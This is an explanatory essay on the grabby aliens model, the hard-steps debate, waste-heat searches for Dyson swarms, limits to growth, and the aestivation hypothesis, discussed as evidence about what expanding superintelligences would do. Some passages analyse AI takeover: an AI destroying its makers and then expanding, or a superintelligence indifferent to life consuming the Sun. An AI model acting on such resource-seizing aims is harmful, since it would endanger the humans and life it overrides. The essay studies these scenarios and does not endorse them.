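Intelligent life could be very unlikely on any one planet and still appear somewhere. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. Hardly any cell gets them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

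Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from their timing. In their model, on a planet where every hard step succeeds, the steps divide the available time into equal parts on average, even if some are far harder than others. Earth's available time is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 13.5 equal parts and therefore 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 4.9 parts and 3.9 steps. Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle estimate for the power in their model and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

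### Why humanity seems early

About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. Suppose a planet around one of them stays habitable for 50 billion years, and life there must pass six hard steps to produce a civilization. Life would be only (1/10)⁶, or one millionth, as likely to finish those steps in the first 5 billion years as over the full 50 billion. Nearly all civilizations on such planets would therefore appear in the distant future.

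Hanson and colleagues add up these chances over all stars, allowing for when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. With six hard steps, humanity would be among the first 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stayed habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity would be among the first 1%.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity seems early because civilizations have a deadline to arise. If grabby civilizations fill the universe in the next few billion years, no new ones can arise after that. Humanity then looks early only when compared with civilizations that will never exist, and its date is ordinary among those that arise before the deadline.

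### Estimating the model's three parameters

The first parameter is the power *n*, which is estimated from Earth's history. The second sets how soon grabby civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. This method doesn't require humans to become grabby. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and guessing from how things bounce that you could jump 1.3 meters; you would learn about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

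The third parameter is how fast grabby civilizations expand. If one starts a billion light-years away, and we ignore the expansion of space, its light reaches us after a billion years. If it spreads at half the speed of light, it arrives after two billion years, so we could watch it coming for a billion. At 90% of light speed, it arrives only about 110 million years after its light does. Slow expanders would be visible from many places they had not yet reached, and would usually look much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones would mostly be either out of sight or already here, and if they were already here, humans would not have evolved. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

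With these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, but their light has not reached us. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If a civilization from Earth expanded too, it would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. If each has some chance of turning grabby, a galaxy with many quiet ones would probably have produced a grabby one by now. The table gives the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations needed before we should expect even one other quiet civilization in a given place.

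| Where we expect one other quiet civilization | Quiet civilizations per grabby one |
|---|---|
| Active somewhere we could now see, at any distance | More than 1,000 |
| Anywhere in our galaxy's past | More than 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | More than 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. One of the model's creators asked Twitter users about humanity's prospects, and the median answer implied about 2.5 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. At that ratio, the expected number of other civilizations in our galaxy's whole history is at most about 1/4,000. The more likely humanity is to spread, the fewer neighbors we should expect to find.

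### Whom should we compare ourselves with?

The argument from earliness treats humanity as a random member of some group, but critics dispute which group. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and 50 civilizations have arisen in each by now. In the first, grabby civilizations allow only 50 more to arise. In the second, no civilization is grabby and 9,950 more arise. A random civilization has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 50 in the first universe, but only a 1 in 200 chance in the second. Our early arrival therefore favors the universe with grabby civilizations by 100 to 1.

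This is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen group. Here the group excludes everyone who lives in a grabby civilization. If it included them, and they outnumbered everyone else by a million to one, a random observer in the first universe would almost certainly live in a grabby civilization, so finding ourselves outside one would favor the second universe by about 10,000 to 1. That reversal assumes that grabby civilizations contain observers. A swarm of machines without experiences would set the same deadline but add no observers to the group.

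Under the rival self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all *possible* observers, which favors universes with more observers in your position. Both universes in the example have 50 civilizations by now, so the fact that we exist at this date doesn't favor either one.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook calculated how much this choice matters. Using the same evidence and a middle set of assumptions about how easily life arises, Cook found a less than 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe under self-indication, but an 85% chance under self-sampling with the group that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use.

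In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that Cook's starting assumptions leave little earliness to explain, because they favor few hard steps and give the longest-lasting habitable planets a median lifetime of about 10 billion years. Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. Cook also tried a median of 500 billion years, and updating on the evidence lowered the estimate to 7 billion. But Hanson points out that most of the remaining probability was then on universes with too few grabby civilizations to set a deadline. Without a deadline, one of the few ways left to explain why we appeared so early is that planets don't stay habitable for long.

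Hanson's reply shows only that a deadline is a possible explanation. He accepts that the puzzle would also disappear if there were few hard steps or if habitable planets were short-lived. Choosing among these explanations requires evidence about planets and evolution, which doesn't depend on how one reasons about observers.

### Could intelligent life arise around long-lived stars?

Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim. A planet has to orbit close to one to stay warm, and would then probably keep the same side facing the star. Flares might also strip away its atmosphere. If such planets can't support advanced life, there is much less future time in which it could arise, and humanity looks less early.

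Hanson and colleagues answer that these problems mainly affect life that follows Earth's path, and that ocean worlds, which are common, would avoid most of them. They also find that the puzzle remains even if small stars are much less suitable for life, unless those stars are excluded almost entirely. Cook agrees that the question is decisive under self-sampling. If planets around long-lived stars can certainly support advanced life, grabby civilizations probably lie in our future even on that approach.

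But a deadline doesn't explain why we orbit a yellow star, because it removes red dwarfs' advantage in lifespan but not in numbers. Cook uses an estimate of 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets around red dwarfs in the observable universe and 10¹⁹ around stars more like the Sun. If all of them were equally good places for life, only about 2% of civilizations would have a sun like ours. *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) says our position could plausibly be luck, at about the 1-in-100 level, and also considers whether red dwarfs have fewer suitable planets or give life less time. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that, if the hard-steps model is right, orbiting a yellow star is unlikely unless planets with one side always facing their star are uninhabitable. Our orbiting the Sun is therefore some evidence against life around red dwarfs, and so against the puzzle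 that the deadline is supposed to solve.

### Were the steps really hard?

Mills and colleagues challenge the idea of hard steps. They examine five candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main evidence that these steps were unlikely is that each seems to have happened only once.

Some evolutionary steps may seem to have happened only once because evidence of other instances was lost. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had happened only once. Then they found that the ancestors of a group of amoebae had captured a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. That group has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion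 years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

A step may also look unique because the first success prevented others. Early life could have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and the oxygen it eventually released would have destroyed the conditions in which life began.

On this account, humans arrived late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. Oxygen, for example, had to build up in the air before animals could live. Intelligent life might then be fairly predictable on planets that change in the same way. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

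On the other hand, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, concluded from when the main transitions happened that their expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Watson, in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps partly because they give the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox. That argument assumes that a universe with many civilizations would look different from ours, which is in dispute if we don't know whether advanced minds expand.

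If Mills and colleagues are right, the power *n* could be close to zero, and the grabby model would lose its main support. The empty sky would also be more puzzling, because civilizations would be common, many would be older than ours, and something would have to stop nearly all of them from spreading visibly. So what we can infer about advanced minds from the empty sky depends more on the hard-steps debate than on the details of the grabby model.

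### What have searches for waste heat found?

According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), a civilization that caught all of a star's light would still give off waste heat, most naturally as mid-infrared radiation, so catching the light wouldn't hide its large energy use. A star inside a Dyson swarm would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared, and so would a galaxy full of such stars.

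*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), the largest search of this kind, covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. If each galaxy were an independent test, this would suggest that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 contain such a civilization. The tests aren't independent, though, because an expanding civilization would take neighboring galaxies together. In the grabby model, a single civilization eventually holds at least as many galaxies as the whole survey covered, and the model predicts that a survey like this would find nothing. The survey also doesn't rule out civilizations that use a smaller share of the starlight.

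In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for Dyson swarms and found seven candidates. All seven are red dwarfs with extra infrared light, which a partial swarm at −170 to 30 °C would produce.

Other astronomers soon suspected that the infrared glow came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. The infrared telescope, WISE, blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so light from such a galaxy can seem to come from the star. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reports radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labeled A, B and G. Their *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) uses sharper radio images to identify the source near G as a distant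 galaxy with an active black hole, about 5 arcseconds from the star.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other six candidates and three newer ones. They compared each star's precise position with the center of its infrared glow and searched deeper images for faint objects nearby.

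| Candidates | Evidence for a background source, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| G | Confirmed |
| B and C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| H and J | Marginal |
| D, E, F and I | No obvious signs |

The last four candidates are still unexplained, but that doesn't mean they are swarms. A galaxy almost exactly behind a star would leave no measurable offset. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven original candidates, and they call for dedicated observations to check.

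Even a confirmed Dyson swarm would not fit the resource-seeking view well. The candidates are isolated red dwarfs among millions of apparently untouched stars. A civilization that enclosed one star and left its neighbors alone would seem to have little interest in taking everything within reach. It might also have started very recently, and a single case couldn't show which explanation was right.

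The search covered about one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars and could detect only swarms that give off a lot of heat. Dormant civilizations that save energy, like those Sandberg and colleagues describe, would give off little. Waiting for more light is unlikely to help soon. In Cook's simulated future that best fits the evidence, the chance that light from a grabby civilization reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

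### Does an empty sky show restraint?

The grabby model assumes that some civilizations expand, so it can't show that advanced minds converge on expansion. Hanson and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to selection. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to move into empty territory, and those that do end up holding most of it. They add that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to this process.

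If only one in every 1,000 civilizations expanded and the rest chose to stay home, grabby civilizations would still fill the universe. Finding expanders nearly everywhere would therefore not show that most minds want to expand. Bostrom's convergence thesis is about what many different agents have reason to do, while the grabby model requires only a small fraction of civilizations to expand.

The empty sky doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because at least four explanations fit it.

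| Explanation | What it would tell us about advanced minds | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are very rare | Almost nothing | Lifeless planets wherever conditions resemble the early Earth's |
| Expanders are too far away to see | Some minds expand | Faint circular borders in the sky around altered regions |
| Civilizations restrain themselves | Most minds limit their growth | Signs of old civilizations that stayed small |
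| Civilizations die early | Little about those that would have survived | Common simple life, and traces of civilizations that didn't last |

If civilizations are common, restraint is hard to defend as the explanation for why we see no expansion, because a few exceptions would be enough for us to see some. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen where we could see them expand, and each has an independent 99% chance of staying small. The chance that all of them stay small is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The same problem applies to the explanation that civilizations die early. Restraint could explain the absence of visible expansion by itself only if it were almost universal, perhaps because growth undermines every civilization that attempts it.

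These calculations assume that civilizations act independently, which may be false. A reader's comment on *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* suggests that one very early civilization could quietly prevent all others from expanding across a huge region. The absence of visible expansion would then reflect that civilization's policy, and the others might still have been as ambitious as the resource-seeking view predicts.

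Finding life elsewhere would make both restraint and early death more plausible explanations, but it wouldn't show which was right. Mills and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, in which ancient life on Mars would show that the early steps were easy and so make it more likely that something stops civilizations later.

### Is it evidence about AI systems built elsewhere?

A civilization that built a superintelligence would have had the means to expand, so its absence from the sky might tell us what such systems want. The strength of this evidence depends on how many have existed. Let *N* be the average number of civilizations that could have built one early enough for us to notice its expansion, and let *q* be the chance that each system expands. If they arise at random, the chance that none expands is

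e^(−qN).

The table compares a view on which 90% of superintelligences expand with one on which only 1% do.

| Average number of civilizations, *N* | Chance of an empty sky if 90% expand | Chance of an empty sky if 1% expand | How strongly an empty sky favors the second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 41% | 99% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 90% | 7,300 to 1 |

Cook's middle assumptions, chosen to match earlier estimates, give a median of about one civilization *ever* arising in a region the size of the observable universe. Fewer would have arisen in time for us to see them, so at that median an empty sky is only weak evidence for either view. But the uncertainty is enormous, and the same assumptions put 26% of the probability on universes where light from grabby civilizations would already have reached everywhere. The empty sky rules those universes out. Civilizations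 may be rarer than assumed, fewer of them may expand, or both.

The table also assumes that we would be here to notice an expanding AI. If such AIs prevent new civilizations from arising in the places they reach, and travel at nearly the speed of light, most new civilizations see an empty sky even when AIs are expanding elsewhere. Someone who reasons by self-sampling among civilizations like ours would then treat the empty sky as weaker evidence than the table suggests.

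Self-indication, by contrast, divides the probability of each possible expansion rate by the rate itself, as Olson and Ord (2021) found in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of civilizations become grabby would end up favoring 1% by 100 to 1. This is because more civilizations like ours can exist before the space runs out when few civilizations expand.

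We still can't infer AI systems' goals from that result. A low rate could mean that most civilizations die before building a superintelligence, that they keep it under control and choose to stay small, or that travel between stars is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think. Only some of these explanations would give us reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence built on Earth.

AI takeover doesn't by itself explain why we see no alien expansion, either. Cook points out that an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and then become grabby itself. Anyone who thinks that AI kills most civilizations therefore also has to explain why those AIs don't expand.

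*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that we see no alien expansion because technological species die out and their machines then stop. In this account, birth rates fall as species gain medicine and contraception, and machines replace the missing workers but never become conscious, so they remain tools. Dougan infers that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. The inference assumes that other civilizations have built advanced machines where we could see them, and that a machine needs consciousness to expand. However, a probe programmed to copy itself would keep doing so after its makers were gone, and the arguments for instrumental convergence require goals and planning but no feelings.

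Machines might also have spread without changing much around them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that searches for galaxy-scale energy use provide evidence against conspicuous expansion but don't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Small probes could refuel from planets without enclosing any stars. If machines had spread this way, the case for resource-seeking on the largest scale would be weaker, because they would have reached countless stars and left nearly all their light unused. The solar system would also be a better place to look for signs of them. The paper cites a proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artifacts, which could survive there even if whatever built them had never harvested a star's energy.

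## Do civilizations have to stop growing in order to last?

Self-restraint could explain why we see no alien civilizations only if almost every civilization practiced it. That might happen if fast growth destroyed every civilization that tried it, leaving only slow growers, as Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. If they are right, even a superintelligence with very ambitious goals might have to limit its growth to survive.

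A population that grows exponentially, by a steady percentage each year, eventually outruns any fixed supply of resources. On Easter Island, in their account, resource depletion probably caused or contributed to a large fall in population. Intelligent populations don't always grow this way, though. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, for example, have not.

Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude only that the lack of observed aliens suggests no civilization has *sustained* exponential growth across the galaxy. Civilizations may have always grown slowly, slowed down in time, or collapsed, perhaps even after filling the galaxy. Those that grow slowly could still settle other stars and explore with small, long-lived probes. Haqq-Misra and Baum also concede that the limit to growth may lie far beyond one planet, in which case a civilization could safely grow exponentially until it had filled its solar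 system.

### How long could steady growth last?

If energy use starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction *a* each year, the time it takes to reach a limit P is

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + a).

The first limit is heat, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up warming the surroundings. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much an Earth-like planet would warm:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

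T₀ is the planet's normal temperature, 288 K (15 °C) for Earth. F is the sunlight the planet absorbs and Q is its waste heat, now about 238 and 0.04 watts per square meter. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. Ecological models suggest that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and warming of about 42 °C could make the planet lose its water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a more extreme limit, a surface temperature at the boiling point of water. The table applies the two formulas to these limits and to the light of the stars, starting from the 20 trillion watts that people used in 2022.

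| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth warms by 6 °C | 630 | 320 | 210 |
| Earth warms by 42 °C | 840 | 420 | 280 |
| Earth's surface reaches 100 °C | 930 | 470 | 310 |
| All of the Sun's output | 3,070 | 1,540 | 1,030 |
| The output of 100 billion Suns | 5,620 | 2,820 | 1,890 |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. The dates when waste heat would warm Earth to dangerous levels are rough, but they depend much more on the growth rate than on anything else. At 1% growth, producing a tenth as much waste heat would delay those dates by only 230 years. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, so Earth would probably reach those levels sooner.

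Solar power on the ground would help less than one might expect, because panels absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed Earth anyway, but covering the whole planet with perfectly dark panels would still warm it by about 27 °C.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* argues that efficiency can't get around the heat limit. This is true of energy use, but a civilization could hold its energy use constant and still get more computing from each joule.

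The speed of light also limits growth, which rules out the last row of the table. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of its stars in 5,620 years. After *t* years, a civilization expanding at the speed of light fills a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years and a volume proportional to *t*³. The volume therefore grows by a fraction 3/*t* each year, which is 3% after a century but only 0.03% after 10,000 years.

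Suppose a civilization that already uses all of the Sun's output begins to expand at light speed. It finds four Sun-like stars in every 1,000 cubic light-years, roughly the density of stars near the Sun, and uses each star's full output immediately. If its energy demand grew by 1% a year, demand would exceed supply within 1,900 years.

### Does a limit on growth give a reason to stop expanding?

Exponential growth therefore has to end, but a civilization can keep expanding. After 10,000 years, the light-speed civilization adds more than a billion cubic light-years of space each year, 10,000 times as much as in its hundredth year. Its percentage growth has slowed only because it already holds so much space.

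Much slower expansion could also fill the galaxy. Suppose ships travel at 1% of light speed, taking 1,000 years to reach stars 10 light-years away, and each colony waits 9,000 years before sending out one ship. The number of colonies at most doubles every 10,000 years, growing by less than 0.01% a year. The frontier still crosses the Milky Way in about 100 million years, a hundredth of the galaxy's age.

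*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), which sets out the reasoning behind the infrared searches, argues that the sustainability solution confuses the growth of one civilization with the spread of many across a galaxy. Colonies around different stars would be more or less independent, so some could collapse while others sent out ships. Sustainability would explain why we see no other civilizations only if none ever managed to launch a colony ship, or if every long-lasting one declined to do so forever.

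Haqq-Misra and Baum also cite McInnes's "light cage", in which a civilization's population grows faster than its frontier can expand, and the civilization collapses. But *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that McInnes also considered a civilization that lets settlements on the frontier grow exponentially while limiting growth in the crowded interior. Such a civilization would avoid collapse and keep expanding.

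The heat limit can be a reason to expand. Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a growing civilization. It can keep growing on its planet and die out, stop growing, or move its industry into space, where it can shed heat over a much larger area. The industries that produce the most heat could also move to lifeless worlds. So a civilization that cared about Earth might protect it by expanding, since using more and more energy without leaving would make Earth uninhabitable.

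Energy use and territory don't have to grow together. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), developed ten scenarios for human technology in 1,000 years. Civilization is stable without growth in three of them, has collapsed into a stable state in two, alternates between growth and collapse in one, and is still growing in four. Only one scenario has growth fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion.

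A companion paper by Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) compares how much energy civilization uses in each scenario with how much territory it occupies. In "Golden Age", civilization extends from Venus to Neptune but uses a third more energy than today. In "Deus Ex Machina", AI systems expand through the solar system and energy use grows by 1% a year. After 1,000 years it is about 17,000 times today's level, which is roughly twice the sunlight that reaches Earth but less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

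The researchers built the scenarios by combining political, economic, social and technological possibilities and discarding the inconsistent combinations, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't measure how likely that kind of future is. All ten scenarios also include humans and Earth's biosphere, so they aren't evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep either. A follow-up, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), warns that alien technology may have little in common with Earth's.

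Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis also describe a path where energy use grows long before territory does. Demand for computing gradually heats Earth, the civilization uses nearly all of the planet as fusion fuel, and it then starts consuming the Sun. They think this would require a highly unified civilization willing to sacrifice the biosphere. A superintelligence that had no rivals and was indifferent to life would meet both conditions.

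### Crises at ever shorter intervals

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a different reason why growth might destroy a civilization. They start from research on cities in which many quantities follow a scaling law,

Y = Y₀N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as total wages or patents, and Y₀ is a constant. For many social quantities β is about 1.2. Doubling the population then multiplies the total by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so each person produces about 15% more.

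If Y stands for the resources a city produces, its population grows according to

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one. The first term is growth from the city's resources, and the second subtracts what the existing population uses. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is greater than 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, its percentage growth rate keeps rising and the equation predicts an infinite population at a finite date. Ignoring maintenance, that date arrives after

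t = E / [(β − 1)Y₀N^(β−1)].

No real population can become infinite, so the city runs short of resources first. It then collapses unless an innovation changes the numbers in the equation and postpones the date. But the population is now larger, so the next crisis comes sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into something like one giant city, and that the same may happen to civilizations elsewhere. Eventually the crises would come faster than anyone could innovate, which Wong and Bartlett call "asymptotic burnout".

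"Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening" argues that a civilization can escape collapse if it recognizes the danger in time and learns to put stability ahead of growth, a change it calls "homeostatic awakening". On this account, a civilization stops expanding whether it collapses or awakens, so we don't see it. The paper's examples of small awakenings include the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. None of these required economic growth to stop, so they are better evidence that societies can give up a particular harmful activity than that they can give up expansion.

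The intervals also shorten slowly when β is 1.2. If nothing else in the equation changes, the population has to grow 32-fold to halve the time to the next crisis, and 100,000-fold to cut it to a tenth. There would then be about 800 trillion people, and their waste heat would probably have made Earth uninhabitable already.

Wong and Bartlett say that a civilization could in theory survive forever by meeting every crisis with an innovation if β is between 1 and 2, but that it would face a final date it couldn't pass if β is above 2. This is true if the population grows by about the same amount between crises. If the population doubles between crises instead, there is a final date for any β above 1. For example, with doubling and a β of 1.2, each interval between crises would be 13% shorter than the last. If the first interval lasted 100 years, infinitely many crises would fall within about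 770 years.

### How far do data on cities support this?

The evidence for the scaling law is fairly good. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* reports that in every year studied from 1998 to 2014, economic output rose faster than population from smaller Brazilian cities to larger ones, with a nearly constant scaling exponent β. Household electricity use, however, is roughly proportional to population, and road surface grows more slowly, according to *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations*. But Wong and Bartlett cite evidence that cities' total energy use grows faster than population.

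Comparing large and small cities also doesn't show what happens when one city grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that in Sweden, a doubling of population was associated with 3.9% higher average wages when comparing different cities, but 9.4% when following the same city over time. Growth over time was therefore more favorable to Wong and Bartlett's equation than the usual comparison, but the difference casts doubt on using one exponent to describe both.

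The argument is weakest where it moves from cities to civilizations. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern at one level often fails at another. Even among cities, β varies by country. For crime, it is about 0.87 in India but above 1 in the United States. They add that the fall of a city such as Babylon was a local collapse, after which the Persian Empire reorganized its resources. Governments can also learn from each other's crises, as they did after Chernobyl.

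Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that no evidence yet supports their hypothesis and that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. They suggest that interactions between machines could raise β further. This might apply to a crowded economy of competing AI systems, but a single superintelligence could plan its growth and wouldn't have to behave like a city. Even a civilization that chose stability could keep spreading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that it might do most of its computing at home and still send cheap probes and backup archives to nearby stars.

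### Waiting for a colder universe

An advanced civilization might also be inactive because it is waiting until it can do more. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. Computers can in principle do most operations without using up energy, by making each step reversible, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization that waits for the universe to cool could do more computation with the same energy.

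Eventually, the coldest thing that can absorb the resulting heat will be the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. This radiation is now at about 2.7 K and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the temperature of faint radiation from the accelerating expansion itself, which doesn't fade. A joule is enough to erase about 4 × 10²² bits at today's temperature and 4 × 10⁵² at the final temperature, hence the claimed gain of a factor of 10³⁰.

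The practical gain would be smaller, because at the final temperature a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause most of the errors. The universe will get that cold in about 270 billion years, and waiting until then would multiply the number of bits a civilization could erase by about 300 million.

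With the full gain from waiting, Earth's mass alone could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization with limited goals might therefore be content to stay home and wait, although it would risk losing everything to an expanding rival. A civilization with unlimited goals would also want distant matter, and would have to claim it before the expansion of space carried it out of reach. It would then leave machines there to stop others from using the matter.

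Waiting therefore saves resources for later use rather than preserving them permanently. It might still protect Earth for a long time. A civilization able to turn mass into energy would lose little by letting the Sun shine while it slept, and life on Earth could end naturally long before it woke up. But its guards might ban humans from launching probes that copy themselves, and it would have no reason to spare Earth if it needed the material sooner.

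There is some evidence against certain kinds of civilizations that save resources. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization trying to save as much mass and energy as possible, including dark matter, would have reason to steer galaxies away from collisions. One that wanted its matter to stay in contact would pull clusters of galaxies together. Both projects would be very visible, but astronomers have seen neither.

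### Is there any advantage in waiting?

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that a civilization doesn't have to send its waste heat into the background radiation. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a hot tank of gas to a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting disorder into the cold tank, until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks are from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the universe outside.

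The present universe is full of such differences, including hot stars beside cold planets. A civilization can use them now without reducing what it can do later, as long as it doesn't let heat escape into the background. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. From then on, the only remaining difference is between its own store of matter and the radiation outside. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to

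T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T),

where T_R is the temperature of the store and T that of the radiation. If the store is 10 times as hot as the radiation, this is about 6.7. If the civilization waits until it is 1,000 times as hot, it is about 992, or 148 times as much. The civilization can put off the need to wait by enclosing some of the radiation in containers and using it as another cold tank, but only as long as it can still find matter to build them with.

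Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra incentive to control as much of it as possible, including matter that seems useless. Their reply weakens the case for sleeping and strengthens the case for seizing matter early. An efficient agent would also want to stop starlight from being lost to space. They hope that a civilization that did this would preserve a few stars as a "grand public art project", but thermodynamics gives it no reason to.

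The argument assumes nearly ideal machines, and Bennett and colleagues say that a more realistic model of the universe could change the results for the far future. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which proposes searching for the faint waste heat of very cold computers, mentions their objection but takes no position on whether waiting is worthwhile. It argues that a civilization short of energy would do best to compute with large, cold radiators. Such a civilization could go unnoticed in ordinary infrared searches while using a lot of power.

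### Could one exception outweigh all the others?

Even if restraint is wise, common and good for survival, it may have little effect on what happens to most matter, because a single expanding civilization could end up with nearly all the galaxy's stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that we could easily be alone. If we are, the empty sky gives us no reason to think that civilizations limit their growth.

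Exceptions can also arise within one civilization. If it has 100 colonies and each has a 0.1% chance per century of producing a breakaway group that expands without limit, it should expect ten such groups in 10,000 years. Machines that copied their goals exactly might produce fewer breakaway groups than human colonies would. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before the probes leave could hold even after colonies lose contact, especially if they are self-enforcing.

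Selection would favor restraint if expansion reliably destroyed the expanders. But the collapse would have to reach every colony before any of them founded another. Neither the heat limit nor the crises in Wong and Bartlett's model would clearly cause such a collapse, because a small settlement around a new star starts with plenty of room to grow.

Sandberg and colleagues accept that civilizations won't all choose the same policy, but argue that one old civilization could impose its policy on the others across a huge region. We might live inside such a region. This idea resembles the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens know about Earth but have agreed to leave it alone.

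Simulations disagree about how easily such an order could form. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) cites a 2011 argument by Hair that the galaxy's first successful civilization could influence all later ones. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) finds that this would require at least one early civilization to last an extremely long time. In the simple model of *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), most settings produce several separate groups. A single group forms only if there are many civilizations, they last several million years on average, and new ones appear at least every few million years.

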